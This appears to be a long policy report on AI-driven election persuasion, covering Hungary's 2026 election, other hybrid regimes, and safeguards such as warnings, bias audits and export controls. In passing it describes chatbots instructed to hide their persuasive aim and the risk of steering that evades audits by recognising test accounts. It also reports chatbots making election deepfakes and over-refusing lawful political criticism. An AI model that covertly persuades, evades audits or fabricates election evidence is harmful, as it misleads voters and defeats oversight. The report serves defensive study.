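Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, took power in Hungary in 2010 and rewrote the electoral rules. Voters elect 106 of the 199 members of parliament in single-member districts and the other 93 from national lists. Before the 2026 election, OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, reported simulations of the lead each main party would need in the national vote.

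| Goal | Lead needed by Tisza, the main challenger | Lead needed by Fidesz |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in parliament | about 3 points | about 0, or slightly behind |
| Two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution | about 17 points | about 13 points |

Another estimate was worse for the opposition. The pollster András Pulai thought Tisza would need to win by 5 or 6 points to get a majority, according to Emerging Europe's *Is Tisza the end, Viktor?*

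District boundaries explain part of the tilt. CER (2026), a British think tank, points out that several Fidesz strongholds had fewer voters than the average district, so each vote there counted for more. In 2024, parliament redrew more than a third of the districts without using an independent body.

A tilt like this changes which elections are close, but doesn't by itself make persuasion more powerful. If the opposition needs a 3-point lead to win power, it has an even chance of doing so when forecasters expect it to lead by 3 points. If it is tied with the government in the forecasts, its chance is less than 1 in 4, assuming the forecasts are as precise as Arden's.

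Hungary's system also magnifies victories, whoever wins. Many mixed systems use list seats to compensate parties that lose in the districts, but Hungary also compensates the winners. In 2022 this helped Fidesz turn 53% of the vote into 68% of the seats. This rule makes persuasion matter more, because the winner gets far more power than its vote share would suggest.

### The media and the AI campaign

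Pro-government outlets made up over 80% of Hungary's traditional media, according to an election report that the Hungarian research institute Political Capital (2026) published with several civil society groups. On M1, the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the airtime in news coverage, mostly in a neutral or positive tone, according to ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), by an international election-monitoring mission. The statement also found that Tisza received 29%, mostly negative.

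Fidesz dominated the Hungarian media but did not have a monopoly. The private channel RTL was broadly balanced, and independent news websites had built up a substantial audience.

From October 2025, the government side regularly used AI-generated videos in its campaign. Many came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a campaign group allied with Fidesz. In *Synthetic Influence*, Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026) recorded how often people played them on Facebook.

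| AI-generated video | Posted by | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon about Tisza's supposed domestic plans | NEM | 28 million |
| A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts | NEM | 17 million |
| Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, taking a young man away to be a soldier | NEM | 10 million |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
| A Hungarian soldier's execution while his daughter waits at home | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | 1.5 million |

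Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters, so these totals include many repeat viewings. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, but Meta's advertising records confirm only that it reached at least 1.9 million people.

NEM reached much of its audience through paid advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook, had banned political advertising across the EU from 6 October 2025, but its filters often failed to identify AI-generated videos as political until the advertisements had run for some time. AI may have helped the campaign most by getting advertisements past the ban, which did not depend on how persuasive the videos were.

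*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes how pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" with absurd promises, such as a tax on pets. A tabloid about these promises went to every household despite a court ruling against the claims. This is the danger described in the hybrid-regime argument, that AI produces falsehoods and a dominant party distributes them. But a party employee could have written the same document in a few days, so AI probably added little.

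In a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians in late March, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-generated or manipulated. The figure was 88% among Tisza supporters and 53% among Fidesz supporters. Tisza supporters may have seen more of these videos, or they may have been better at recognising them. Over a third of respondents said they had mistaken a fake video for a real one, and 90% thought such videos were completely unacceptable in politics.

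### How Tisza responded

Tisza used little AI itself. Magyar filled social media with rallies, livestreams and jokes, some mocking Fidesz's AI videos, according to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report for pro-democracy campaigners. After Orbán posted a video in which an AI-generated Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, gave Magyar orders by phone, Magyar announced legal action and asked supporters to report the post to Meta.

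EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) found that Tisza's own programme falsely presented some prices as having risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010. A smaller opposition party, the Democratic Coalition, benefited from AI videos by an allied news outlet that mocked Hungarians abroad for supporting Orbán. Each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 views, and the party won 1.1% of the vote.

Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as Tisza's but got half as many interactions. AI can make posts cheaper to produce, but Fidesz had too few people who wanted to read and share them.

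### The result

Tisza won 53.2% of the national list vote and Fidesz 38.6%, a margin of 14.6 points. Tisza took 141 seats, Fidesz 52 and the far-right Mi Hazánk six. The widely quoted figures of about 55% to 37% seem to leave out some or all of the postal votes from Hungarians abroad, 84% of which went to Fidesz.

Tisza won a two-thirds majority with a smaller lead than the 17 points in the simulations. The rules that magnify victories gave it 71% of the seats, a larger share than Fidesz got in 2022.

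### Why Fidesz lost

Political Capital reports that most Hungarians' living standards had deteriorated since autumn 2022, that inflation became the highest in the EU, and that public services declined severely. Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, object that Fidesz had survived stagnation and corruption before by blaming Brussels, migrants or Ukraine. But its last victory was in April 2022, before most of this decline, so its earlier wins don't show that blaming others could have saved it this time.

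The government's main message had also become less effective. In an interview by Teczár (2026), *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, Péter Krekó says that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front in Ukraine. Fidesz repeated this threat in 2026, but the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war had fallen from 46% to 29% in a year. Ágnes Urbán, who directs Mérték Media Monitor, suggests in the same interview that fear can't keep rising for four years. If so, more vivid videos of the war couldn't have done much to revive that fear.

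Tisza also warned voters about smears in advance, which researchers call prebunking. Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, told supporters which attacks to expect, sometimes drawing on leaks, so that they had already heard the answer when an attack came. Journalists and security experts did the same for Russian interference. These warnings probably helped, but we can't tell how much because there was no comparison group of Hungarians who saw the attacks without the warnings.

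Local organising let Tisza reach voters without the television stations. The party had more than 2,500 local groups, and Magyar visited over 700 towns and villages. About 50,000 people volunteered, according to András Simor, a speaker at the event summarised in Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026). American field experiments found that campaign contact rarely changes votes in a general election, but American voters have usually heard both sides already. Volunteers had more new information to offer in Hungarian villages where most of the news came from the government.

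Demeny and Krekó add that Fidesz's leaders believed their own media. After years of hearing that Orbán was uniquely competent and the opposition weak, they failed to notice Tisza's appeal and stuck with a failing strategy. The polls fit this explanation. OSW reported that in March the government-linked institute Nézőpont had Fidesz about 6 points ahead, while the independent Medián had Tisza 23 points ahead. Medián was closer to the result, though it overestimated Tisza's lead by more than 8 points. But a friendly poll may be meant to encourage supporters, so Nézőpont's figures don't show what Orbán privately expected.

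AI may even have hurt Fidesz. Urbán thinks the party used it too early and too crudely, and that seeing propaganda pushed other Hungarians, especially the young, to become politically active. The survey's 90% disapproval is consistent with this view, but people can disapprove of a video and still be influenced by it.

These accounts aren't independent. Krekó runs Political Capital, co-wrote three of the analyses and was one of Teczár's two interviewees, so agreement among the accounts is weaker evidence than it looks.

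### What one defeat can show about AI

Hungary's election is good evidence that AI-generated propaganda and a dominant media system can't always save an unpopular government, but it tells us little about the size of AI's effect. To keep Tisza from a majority, Fidesz would have needed to cut the margin from 14.6 points to about 3 by winning over roughly 370,000 Tisza voters. Without the AI videos, Fidesz would have lost by 17.6 points if they had narrowed the margin by 3 points, or by 11.6 if they had widened it by 3. Tisza would have won in either case, although a lead of 11.6 points might not have given it two-thirds of the seats.

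The election also tested only one kind of AI persuasion. Fidesz mainly used AI to make videos and images, whereas the large effects in survey experiments came from conversations with AI. A ruling party that controlled a popular chatbot might persuade more people, or it might face the same distrust.

Comparing districts within Hungary could be more informative than the national result. Two pages of unknown origin aimed 473 advertisements, many with AI-generated war scenes, at one district near Budapest, where the justice minister was standing. Four of the videos each had 182,000 to 210,000 plays in a district with about 76,000 voters. If Fidesz's vote held up better there than in similar districts nearby, that would suggest the advertisements worked, though a minister's district may be unusual in other ways.

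### Venezuela: when the government controls the count

Orbán conceded defeat, but Political Capital thinks his government could have used its claims of Ukrainian and EU interference to contest a closer result. IDM's *Scenarios for the 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections* (2026) had also examined how the outgoing parliament could restrict a new government. In a closer election, persuasion might have mattered because it gave loyal supporters a reason to reject the result, even if it won no extra votes.

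In Venezuela, winning over the voters was not enough for the opposition to take power. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the electoral authority declared that Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by about 52% to 43%, but it never published results by polling station. Opposition volunteers had collected official tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed González winning by about 67% to 30%. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and stayed in office until American forces captured him a year later.

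In 2023, Venezuelan state television broadcast videos in which AI-generated presenters on a fake English-language news channel praised the economy. The videos had little to do with Maduro's survival, however many people they convinced, because he stayed in power after apparently losing by a huge margin. The volunteers who saved the tally sheets damaged his claim to have won more than a better advertisement could have.

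Journalists used AI differently after the vote, when police were arresting critics. In a project called Operación Retuit, news organisations had two AI-generated presenters, "La Chama" and "El Pana", read their reports so that no reporter had to appear on camera. The AI presenters protected the reporters, but human presenters would have been just as persuasive.

Belarus's exiled opposition had tried something similar in February 2024, when it presented a chatbot as a parliamentary candidate that the police couldn't arrest. The chatbot wasn't on the ballot, and the election couldn't have removed the government anyway.

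### Pakistan: a voice from prison

Imran Khan, Pakistan's most prominent opposition leader, was in prison before the February 2024 election. In December 2023 his party, the PTI, held an online rally that included a four-minute speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers and read in an AI copy of his voice. The rally had more than 4.5 million views across social media, despite internet disruptions. In later fake recordings, Khan and other PTI politicians appeared to urge supporters to boycott the vote, so the same technology also helped his opponents.

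The PTI had lost the right to use its cricket-bat symbol, which many illiterate voters used to find the party on the ballot. Its candidates had to stand as independents, each with a different symbol. They still won 93 seats, more than any party, but not a majority. Rival parties formed the government, and the PTI accused the authorities of changing results during the count.

Khan's speech is the best-known example of AI giving an opposition leader something he couldn't otherwise have had. An aide could have read the speech aloud, though, so AI added only the sound of Khan's voice. That may have mattered to supporters who wanted a sign that he was still leading them, but no one has measured whether it brought more of them to the polls.

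Oppositions may have more to gain from AI persuasion than rulers do. An opposition message will be newer than the government's to people who have heard mostly state television, and an opposition party is more likely to be short of money, staff and safe places to speak. Pakistan's government could still limit the benefit without a better message, for example by suspending mobile phone services, as it did on election day.

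### Turkey: a closer contest

Turkey's presidential election of May 2023 was closer to the invented case of Corvia. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been in power for two decades. According to an opposition member of the broadcasting regulator, the state broadcaster TRT gave him more than 32 hours of coverage in April, compared with 32 minutes for his rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. But votes still counted, and Erdoğan's 49.5% in the first round was just short of the majority he needed. He won the runoff by 52.2% to 47.8%.

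A week before the first round, Erdoğan showed a rally a doctored version of a Kılıçdaroğlu advertisement that made leaders of the PKK, a banned Kurdish militant group, appear to support it. Ordinary video editing was enough to make the fake, so AI would have added little. Another candidate, Muharrem İnce, withdrew three days before the vote after an alleged sex tape circulated. He called it a deepfake, and voters could not easily check whether he was right.

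The runoff margin was about 2.3 million votes, so Kılıçdaroğlu would have needed nearly 1.2 million of Erdoğan's voters to switch. A half-point shift toward Erdoğan could have given him a first-round win, but he became president anyway. Even in a tilted and fairly close election, the small effects that researchers have found outside surveys would probably not have changed who governed.

### Can a close election lead to consolidation?

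AI matters most in countries between democracy and autocracy, although many governments that later weakened democracy first came to power by large margins. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's 1998 election by 16 points, Erdoğan's party finished 15 points ahead in Turkey in 2002, and Fidesz led by 33 points in Hungary in 2010. Large victories make consolidation easier because they can give a party enough seats to change the constitution. AI is most likely to decide close elections, which tend to give the winner less power to consolidate, so the estimate for Corvia is too pessimistic.

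There are exceptions. In Poland's 2015 election, the Law and Justice party won a majority of seats with under 38% of the vote, partly because a left-wing coalition fell about 69,000 votes short of the 8% it needed to enter parliament. The new government then took control of the constitutional court and public television. In 2017, Turkish voters approved a much more powerful presidency by 51.4% to 48.6%. The recent decline in American democracy also followed a fairly close presidential election in 2024.

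Elected leaders now cause a large share of democratic breakdowns. In *How Democracies Fall Apart*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz attributed 40% of democratic failures between 2000 and 2010 to populist leaders who dismantled democracy from within, about the same share as coups. Yascha Mounk and Jordan Kyle found that 23% of populist governments since 1990 had caused significant democratic backsliding, compared with 6% of other elected governments. The 23% is close to the one in four assumed for Corvia, but significant backsliding usually stops well short of a closed autocracy. People may also be quicker to call a leader populist once he has attacked the courts, which would inflate the 23%.

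Backsliding is often reversible. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem found that 73% of backsliding episodes in the past 30 years were followed by a turn back towards democracy, and that most of these turns restored democracy to its earlier level or a higher one. Other political scientists have replied that many recent recoveries faded within about five years. If consolidation is often temporary, 160 units is too high an estimate of its average harm, but the average is hard to determine while so many recoveries are new.

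Close elections can also stop backsliding. Jair Bolsonaro, who had attacked Brazil's courts and voting system as president, lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 1.8 points in 2022. AI persuasion could have kept him in office just as easily as it could have brought a leader like him to power.

Hungary's recovery is still in its early stages. Tisza has the two-thirds majority that once let Fidesz rewrite the constitution, and in its first 100 days it reshaped the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, which *Breaking the Spell* calls "not always without controversy". It also inherited electoral rules that magnify its victories and hasn't yet had to give them up.

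## Where would safeguards prevent the most harm?

The evidence for safeguards is strongest in democratic elections. In experiments, a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, and a democracy can require such warnings by law. In closed autocracies, outsiders can do little about what the state tells its citizens, but they may be able to slow the supply of surveillance technology. Safeguards would prevent the most harm in hybrid regimes if outsiders could protect even a small share of voters there without the government's help.

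| Safeguard | What it acts on | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures and warnings | How far a conversation moves people | Lawmakers and AI companies, though anyone can publish a warning |
| Limits on campaign chatbots | How many people the chatbots reach | AI companies, election regulators |
| Audits for hidden bias | Whether a company can steer its chatbot unnoticed | Researchers, regulators |
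| Export controls | The police's ability to identify and track people | Governments of exporting countries |
| Company bans on surveillance | The analysis of people's messages and records | AI companies |
| Filtering training data | State propaganda in a model's answers | Model developers |
| Access to uncensored information | What people hear besides the state's account | Foreign governments, charities, AI companies |

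### Telling people what a chatbot is for

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. This disclosure alone seems to offer almost no protection against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone got the same chatbot, but the researchers randomly varied what they told people about it.

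The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent EU-style AI label. It moved them by only 6.3 points in a third group that also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim.

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, and almost 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels also failed to make written policy messages less persuasive.

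Revealing a chatbot's instructions works only if the persuader is honest about them, and a government that secretly steers a chatbot won't reveal them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. It told people that someone can prompt an AI model to persuade or manipulate them, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue.

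Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the chatbots' persuasive effect by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no clear difference. The effect of the general warning alone fell just short of statistical significance in that experiment, though the warning cut persuasion by 46% across both experiments. People's overall trust in AI barely changed.

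A teacher, a journalist or an opposition party could give a warning like this. Péter Magyar did something similar in Hungary when he told supporters which smears to expect.

Warnings may work less well in daily life than in the study, where participants read them just before chatting and researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. People may stop noticing a banner that appears every day. There is also less persuasion to prevent in ordinary use. In the earlier example of an even race, halving the chatbot's effect would cut the chance that it changed the winner from 1.5% to 0.75%. A general warning might also make people doubt accurate answers, which would harm someone using a foreign chatbot to get around censorship.

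### Limits on campaign chatbots

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company bans political advertisements on ChatGPT. It also forbids using its products for "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use them for work such as translation and internal briefings.

It is unknown how much campaigning an AI company prevents by banning campaigns from using its model, and a campaign can switch to another company's. If only one side obeys, the ban could do more harm than good, because the effects of two equally persuasive chatbots would have cancelled out. A law covering every campaign would avoid that problem, but American courts might reject it as a restriction on political speech.

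### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI companies' election safeguards between February and August 2026. The safeguards worked well for text and badly for images.

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden describes a study he co-authored. Testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and asked six popular chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. All six rejected the claims every time, even under repeated questioning. But a third of the responses contained a factual error, and half had either an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

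The testers then asked for fake evidence, and every image, video and audio tool they tried produced some, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When shown the images, most chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated, including some that had made them.

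A safeguard in one tool was also easy to undo with another. Runway's video tool replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a scene of ballot tampering, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back on request.

When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT now drew cartoons instead of realistic fakes, but Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images.

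These tests show what the tools will make, but not whether the fakes changed anyone's vote. The text results are more reassuring for elections, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a rumour will probably get a correction. These results also show that companies can build an effective safeguard when they choose to.

### Checking chatbots for hidden bias

Velez and colleagues propose independent audits to catch a company that secretly steers its chatbot. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could ask the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political. Users in their trial only slightly noticed the hidden persuasion, but an auditor who compares answers side by side should do much better.

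Steering is far easier to detect in a chatbot's answers than in an election result. In the earlier example, researchers needed about 157,000 people in each of two groups to detect a steered chatbot's effect on votes. In the basic income trial, the steered chatbot brought up the policy in about 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary version would have brought it up in 0.5%, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 350 realistic test conversations per version.

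That calculation assumes the auditor knows which subject to check. An auditor checking a hundred subjects would need more conversations, and some of the differences found would be due to chance. A company might also recognise the test accounts and stop steering only for them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Steering towards one party on many subjects would be easier to catch, since it would change many answers.

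An audit prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. If an audit shows that a company slanted its chatbot's answers, customers may leave and a regulator can fine the company. Researchers outside China have already documented a slant in Chinese chatbots' answers, but the companies can't correct it without breaking Chinese law.

### What the law requires now

Europe has the broadest rules, although some of the most relevant ones don't apply yet.

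| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans harmful manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| EU political advertising regulation | Advertisements must show who paid, what they cost and whom they target | Applies in full since 10 October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes must carry a label | Applies since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
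| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management and human oversight for AI used in policing or to influence votes | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| US state deepfake laws | Usually a disclaimer, sometimes a ban | In effect in 29 states in August 2026 |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Licences to export listed surveillance technology | Applies since September 2021 |
| US controls on facial recognition exports | Licences for sales that could support repression | Proposed in July 2024, still not final in August 2026 |

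The EU's high-risk rules probably cover campaign chatbots, because the rules include AI intended to influence how people vote. The EU postponed these rules by 16 months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm Cooley lists a later deadline, 2 August 2030, for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which would include many police systems.

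Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the political advertising regulation is a better model for chatbots than Article 50 because it requires advertisers to reveal who is behind a message. The European Commission is also setting up a public archive of online political advertisements. But the regulation doesn't cover chatbots, and it has led Meta and Google to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025).

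Parties and campaign groups can no longer use sponsored posts on those platforms (Euronews, 2025). In a hybrid regime, this restriction probably hurts the opposition more, because the ruling party still has television. In Hungary, it also gave an advantage to the group that got its AI videos past Meta's filters.

Congress has set no national standard for election deepfakes, so the law varies by state. According to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states with laws in effect require disclosure. Most of the AI ads that researchers identified before the midterms had no disclaimer, and the labelling experiments suggest that disclaimers would have made little difference to how persuasive the ads were.

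Stronger laws have conflicted with the constitutional right to free speech. A judge struck down a California law that would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates close to elections if users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Another judge struck down Hawaii's deepfake ban after the satirical website the Babylon Bee challenged it, finding that the ban restricted protected political speech, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

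### Controlling surveillance exports

Export controls don't require cooperation from the ruler who wants to buy the technology. The evidence that police facial recognition reduces unrest in China gives exporting countries a reason to restrict its export, but doesn't show that restrictions would work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), a US export regulator, proposed controls on facial recognition exports and on Americans' support for foreign security agencies. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), six members of Congress from both parties asked the government to complete those controls. They wrote that companies can still legally sell facial recognition for domestic surveillance to security agencies in countries of concern. They also asked for controls on systems that identify people by their walk or heartbeat.

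The United States can already put individual companies on its Entity List, which restricts what they may buy from American suppliers. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the listing was for supplying Egypt with technology used for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine soon announced that it was pulling out of 56 countries it considered undemocratic, and the US government removed it from the list that October. The threat of losing American suppliers can therefore change a company's behaviour quickly, but this case doesn't show what the governments in those countries bought instead.

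Europe's rules also have gaps. Human Rights Watch (2026) says EU governments must consider the risk of repression before approving exports, but surveillance technology still reaches abusive governments. The exports it found include phone-interception systems and hacking software sent from EU countries such as Bulgaria and Poland to destinations such as Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to a summary by the Balkan Civil Society Development Network. Outsiders struggle to check export decisions because officials often withhold the details as trade secrets or for national security.

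When one supplier withdraws, another can often replace it. In the data from Beraja and colleagues, the United States accounted for only about 13% of international surveillance AI deals, so even a complete American ban would leave most sellers in business. A ban could still help if the alternatives were worse, or if a system already in use depended on American repairs and updates.

Trade policy can also override human rights concerns. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a rule to extend American export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those already restricted. The US government published the rule in September 2025 but, during trade talks with China, suspended it until 10 November 2026.

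### When a company sets the limit

AI companies can refuse surveillance work even if no law requires it, and OpenAI has banned accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to help design monitoring tools. But the limits a company sets are weaker when the customer is its own government.

Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1.

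The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning is a problem for company-level safeguards in general, because a company can't enforce limits on its model without some continuing influence over it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic could at least challenge the government in court, which a Chinese AI company could hardly do, but a government that loses such a case can still look for a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

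### Downloadable models

A government can also avoid a company's conditions by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. The developer then can't see how the government uses the model, close its account or update the safeguards. The government can train away the model's refusals and give it any instructions it likes.

Downloadable models are already persuasive. In a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One conversation moved views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. The gap could be partly due to chance, and both effects are large. If every major American company banned the use of its models for political persuasion, a party or security service would lose some persuasiveness but could continue with a downloadable model.

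Some safeguards don't depend on who controls the model. Warnings are directed at the listener, and auditors can test any chatbot open to the public, whatever model it runs on. Regulators can fine a domestic campaign for breaking the rules whether it uses a downloaded model or a commercial one. None of these safeguards would reveal a private system that reads citizens' messages for the police.

Reading an entire country's messages takes a lot of computing power, so controls on computer chips might make such systems more expensive. But Miller & Chevalier report that the United States relaxed controls on some advanced chips in January 2026.

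### Better information for people under censorship

Developers can try to remove state propaganda from web text before training a model on it. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a downloadable model covering 34 European languages. They first excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda sources. Much anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material remained, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 groups by topic and removed groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

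Blocking websites alone would miss most of the problem because so many copies are on ordinary sites, as the research on Chinese state text also suggests. But removing whole topics also removes independent Russian journalism about the war and writing by gay Russians. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, but those tests wouldn't show whether its political answers became more accurate. Adding independent reporting might work better than removing topics, though publishers who block AI companies' web crawlers would first have to agree.

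People also need a reason to seek out uncensored information. In the Beijing experiment, free access to blocked websites changed almost nothing until students earned small quiz prizes for reading foreign news. The four quizzes cost at most $10 per student, so a charity could probably afford encouragement as well as access. Organisers would need to consider that participants may be punished for bypassing censorship.

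AI companies could help more directly by stopping their models from refusing to produce lawful criticism of repressive governments. Most models in the Oversight Board's tests sometimes refused. Companies could also test whether answers about a government are as accurate in its own language as in English. A ruler can block the chatbot but can't veto either change. No experiment has yet shown how much these changes would affect political beliefs in a censored country.

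### Which priority comes first?

Courts and regulators enforce rules most reliably in secure democracies, where the next election can also undo much of the harm. The harm may last longest in closed autocracies, but there the people who would enforce the rules work for the ruler. Anyone deciding where to direct money or attention has to weigh how enforceable the safeguards are against how long the harm would last.

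| Priority | Severity | Reach of outside actors | Evidence that safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close elections in democracies | Usually limited by the next election | High: lawmakers, courts and AI companies can all act | Warnings and disclosure of intent halved persuasion in experiments, but nobody has tested them in a real election |
| Elections in hybrid regimes | High if the winner can end fair competition | Medium: foreign AI companies and the local opposition can act, the courts often won't | Indirect: the experiments took place in freer countries, and Hungary's opposition warned voters with apparent success |
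| Surveillance supply to autocracies | Highest, since control can last for decades | Low to medium: exporters control their own sales but not China's | Surveillance seems to reduce unrest, but there is little evidence on whether export controls reduce repression |

In the example of the three invented countries, the ranking depends heavily on assumptions. In democratic Arden, a law that halved the chatbots' reach prevented 0.08 units of harm. In Corvia, the hybrid regime, the expected harm was 2.4 units, so outsiders could do as much good by preventing only a thirtieth of it. A warning that halves persuasion would do this if it reached one in 15 users of the ruling party's chatbot. But if Corvia's ruler can overturn nine in ten narrow defeats, the expected harm from persuasion is only 0.24 units, and the warning would have to reach two-thirds of those users.

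Suppose foreign surveillance cameras and software raise the chance that Belmar's ruler stays in power by one percentage point. With 160 units of harm at stake, that adds 1.6 units of expected harm. Export controls that removed a twentieth of this, or 0.08 units, would prevent as much harm as Arden's law. If another supplier replaced all the cameras and software, the controls would prevent no harm.

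Close elections therefore come first for someone who trusts the experiments on warnings and doubts that outsiders can achieve much elsewhere. Hybrid regimes come first if votes there still count and warnings can reach people without the government's permission. Limiting surveillance exports comes first if cameras keep rulers in power for years and the main exporting countries can act together. Such limits are also somewhat urgent, because systems that police have already installed will keep working after a ban.

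Many institutions don't have to choose among these safeguards, because their powers already limit what they can do. An American state can require disclaimers but can't license exports, and the reverse is true of a trade ministry. The ranking matters more to charities, researchers and AI companies, which can work on all three.

EU membership doesn't guarantee enforcement either. In March 2025, weeks after the EU's restrictions on police facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use the technology to identify people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride. Digital rights groups argued that this broke EU law. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest Pride that June.

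### When a safeguard becomes censorship

A rule against deceptive political content gives someone the power to decide what is deceptive. In October 2022, Turkey's parliament made spreading false information punishable by up to three years in prison. The law didn't stop President Erdoğan from showing a doctored version of an opposition advertisement at a rally seven months later. In a hybrid regime, the government could likewise use a ban on deepfakes to punish opposition satire while ignoring its own fakes.

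Disclosure rules are less dangerous because they add information instead of removing it, but they can still expose people. Colorado and Utah require some political deepfakes to include details such as who created them. That may be reasonable there, but the same rule in Venezuela would have identified the journalists who used AI presenters to hide from the police. A disclosure law could protect such people by applying only to paid advertising and official campaigns.

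Even directing voters to official sources can mislead them. ChatGPT now links to election officials for voting information, and OpenAI treats them as the authority on certified results. That makes sense where officials count honestly, but in Venezuela in 2024, a chatbot following the same rule would have named Maduro the winner. Norden worries about a milder version of this problem in the United States, where many of the chatbots' broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He doesn't know what chatbots will do if agencies they used to rely on start publishing false claims. As a precaution, a chatbot could report who announced a result, who disputes it, and whether the authorities have published the count from each polling station.
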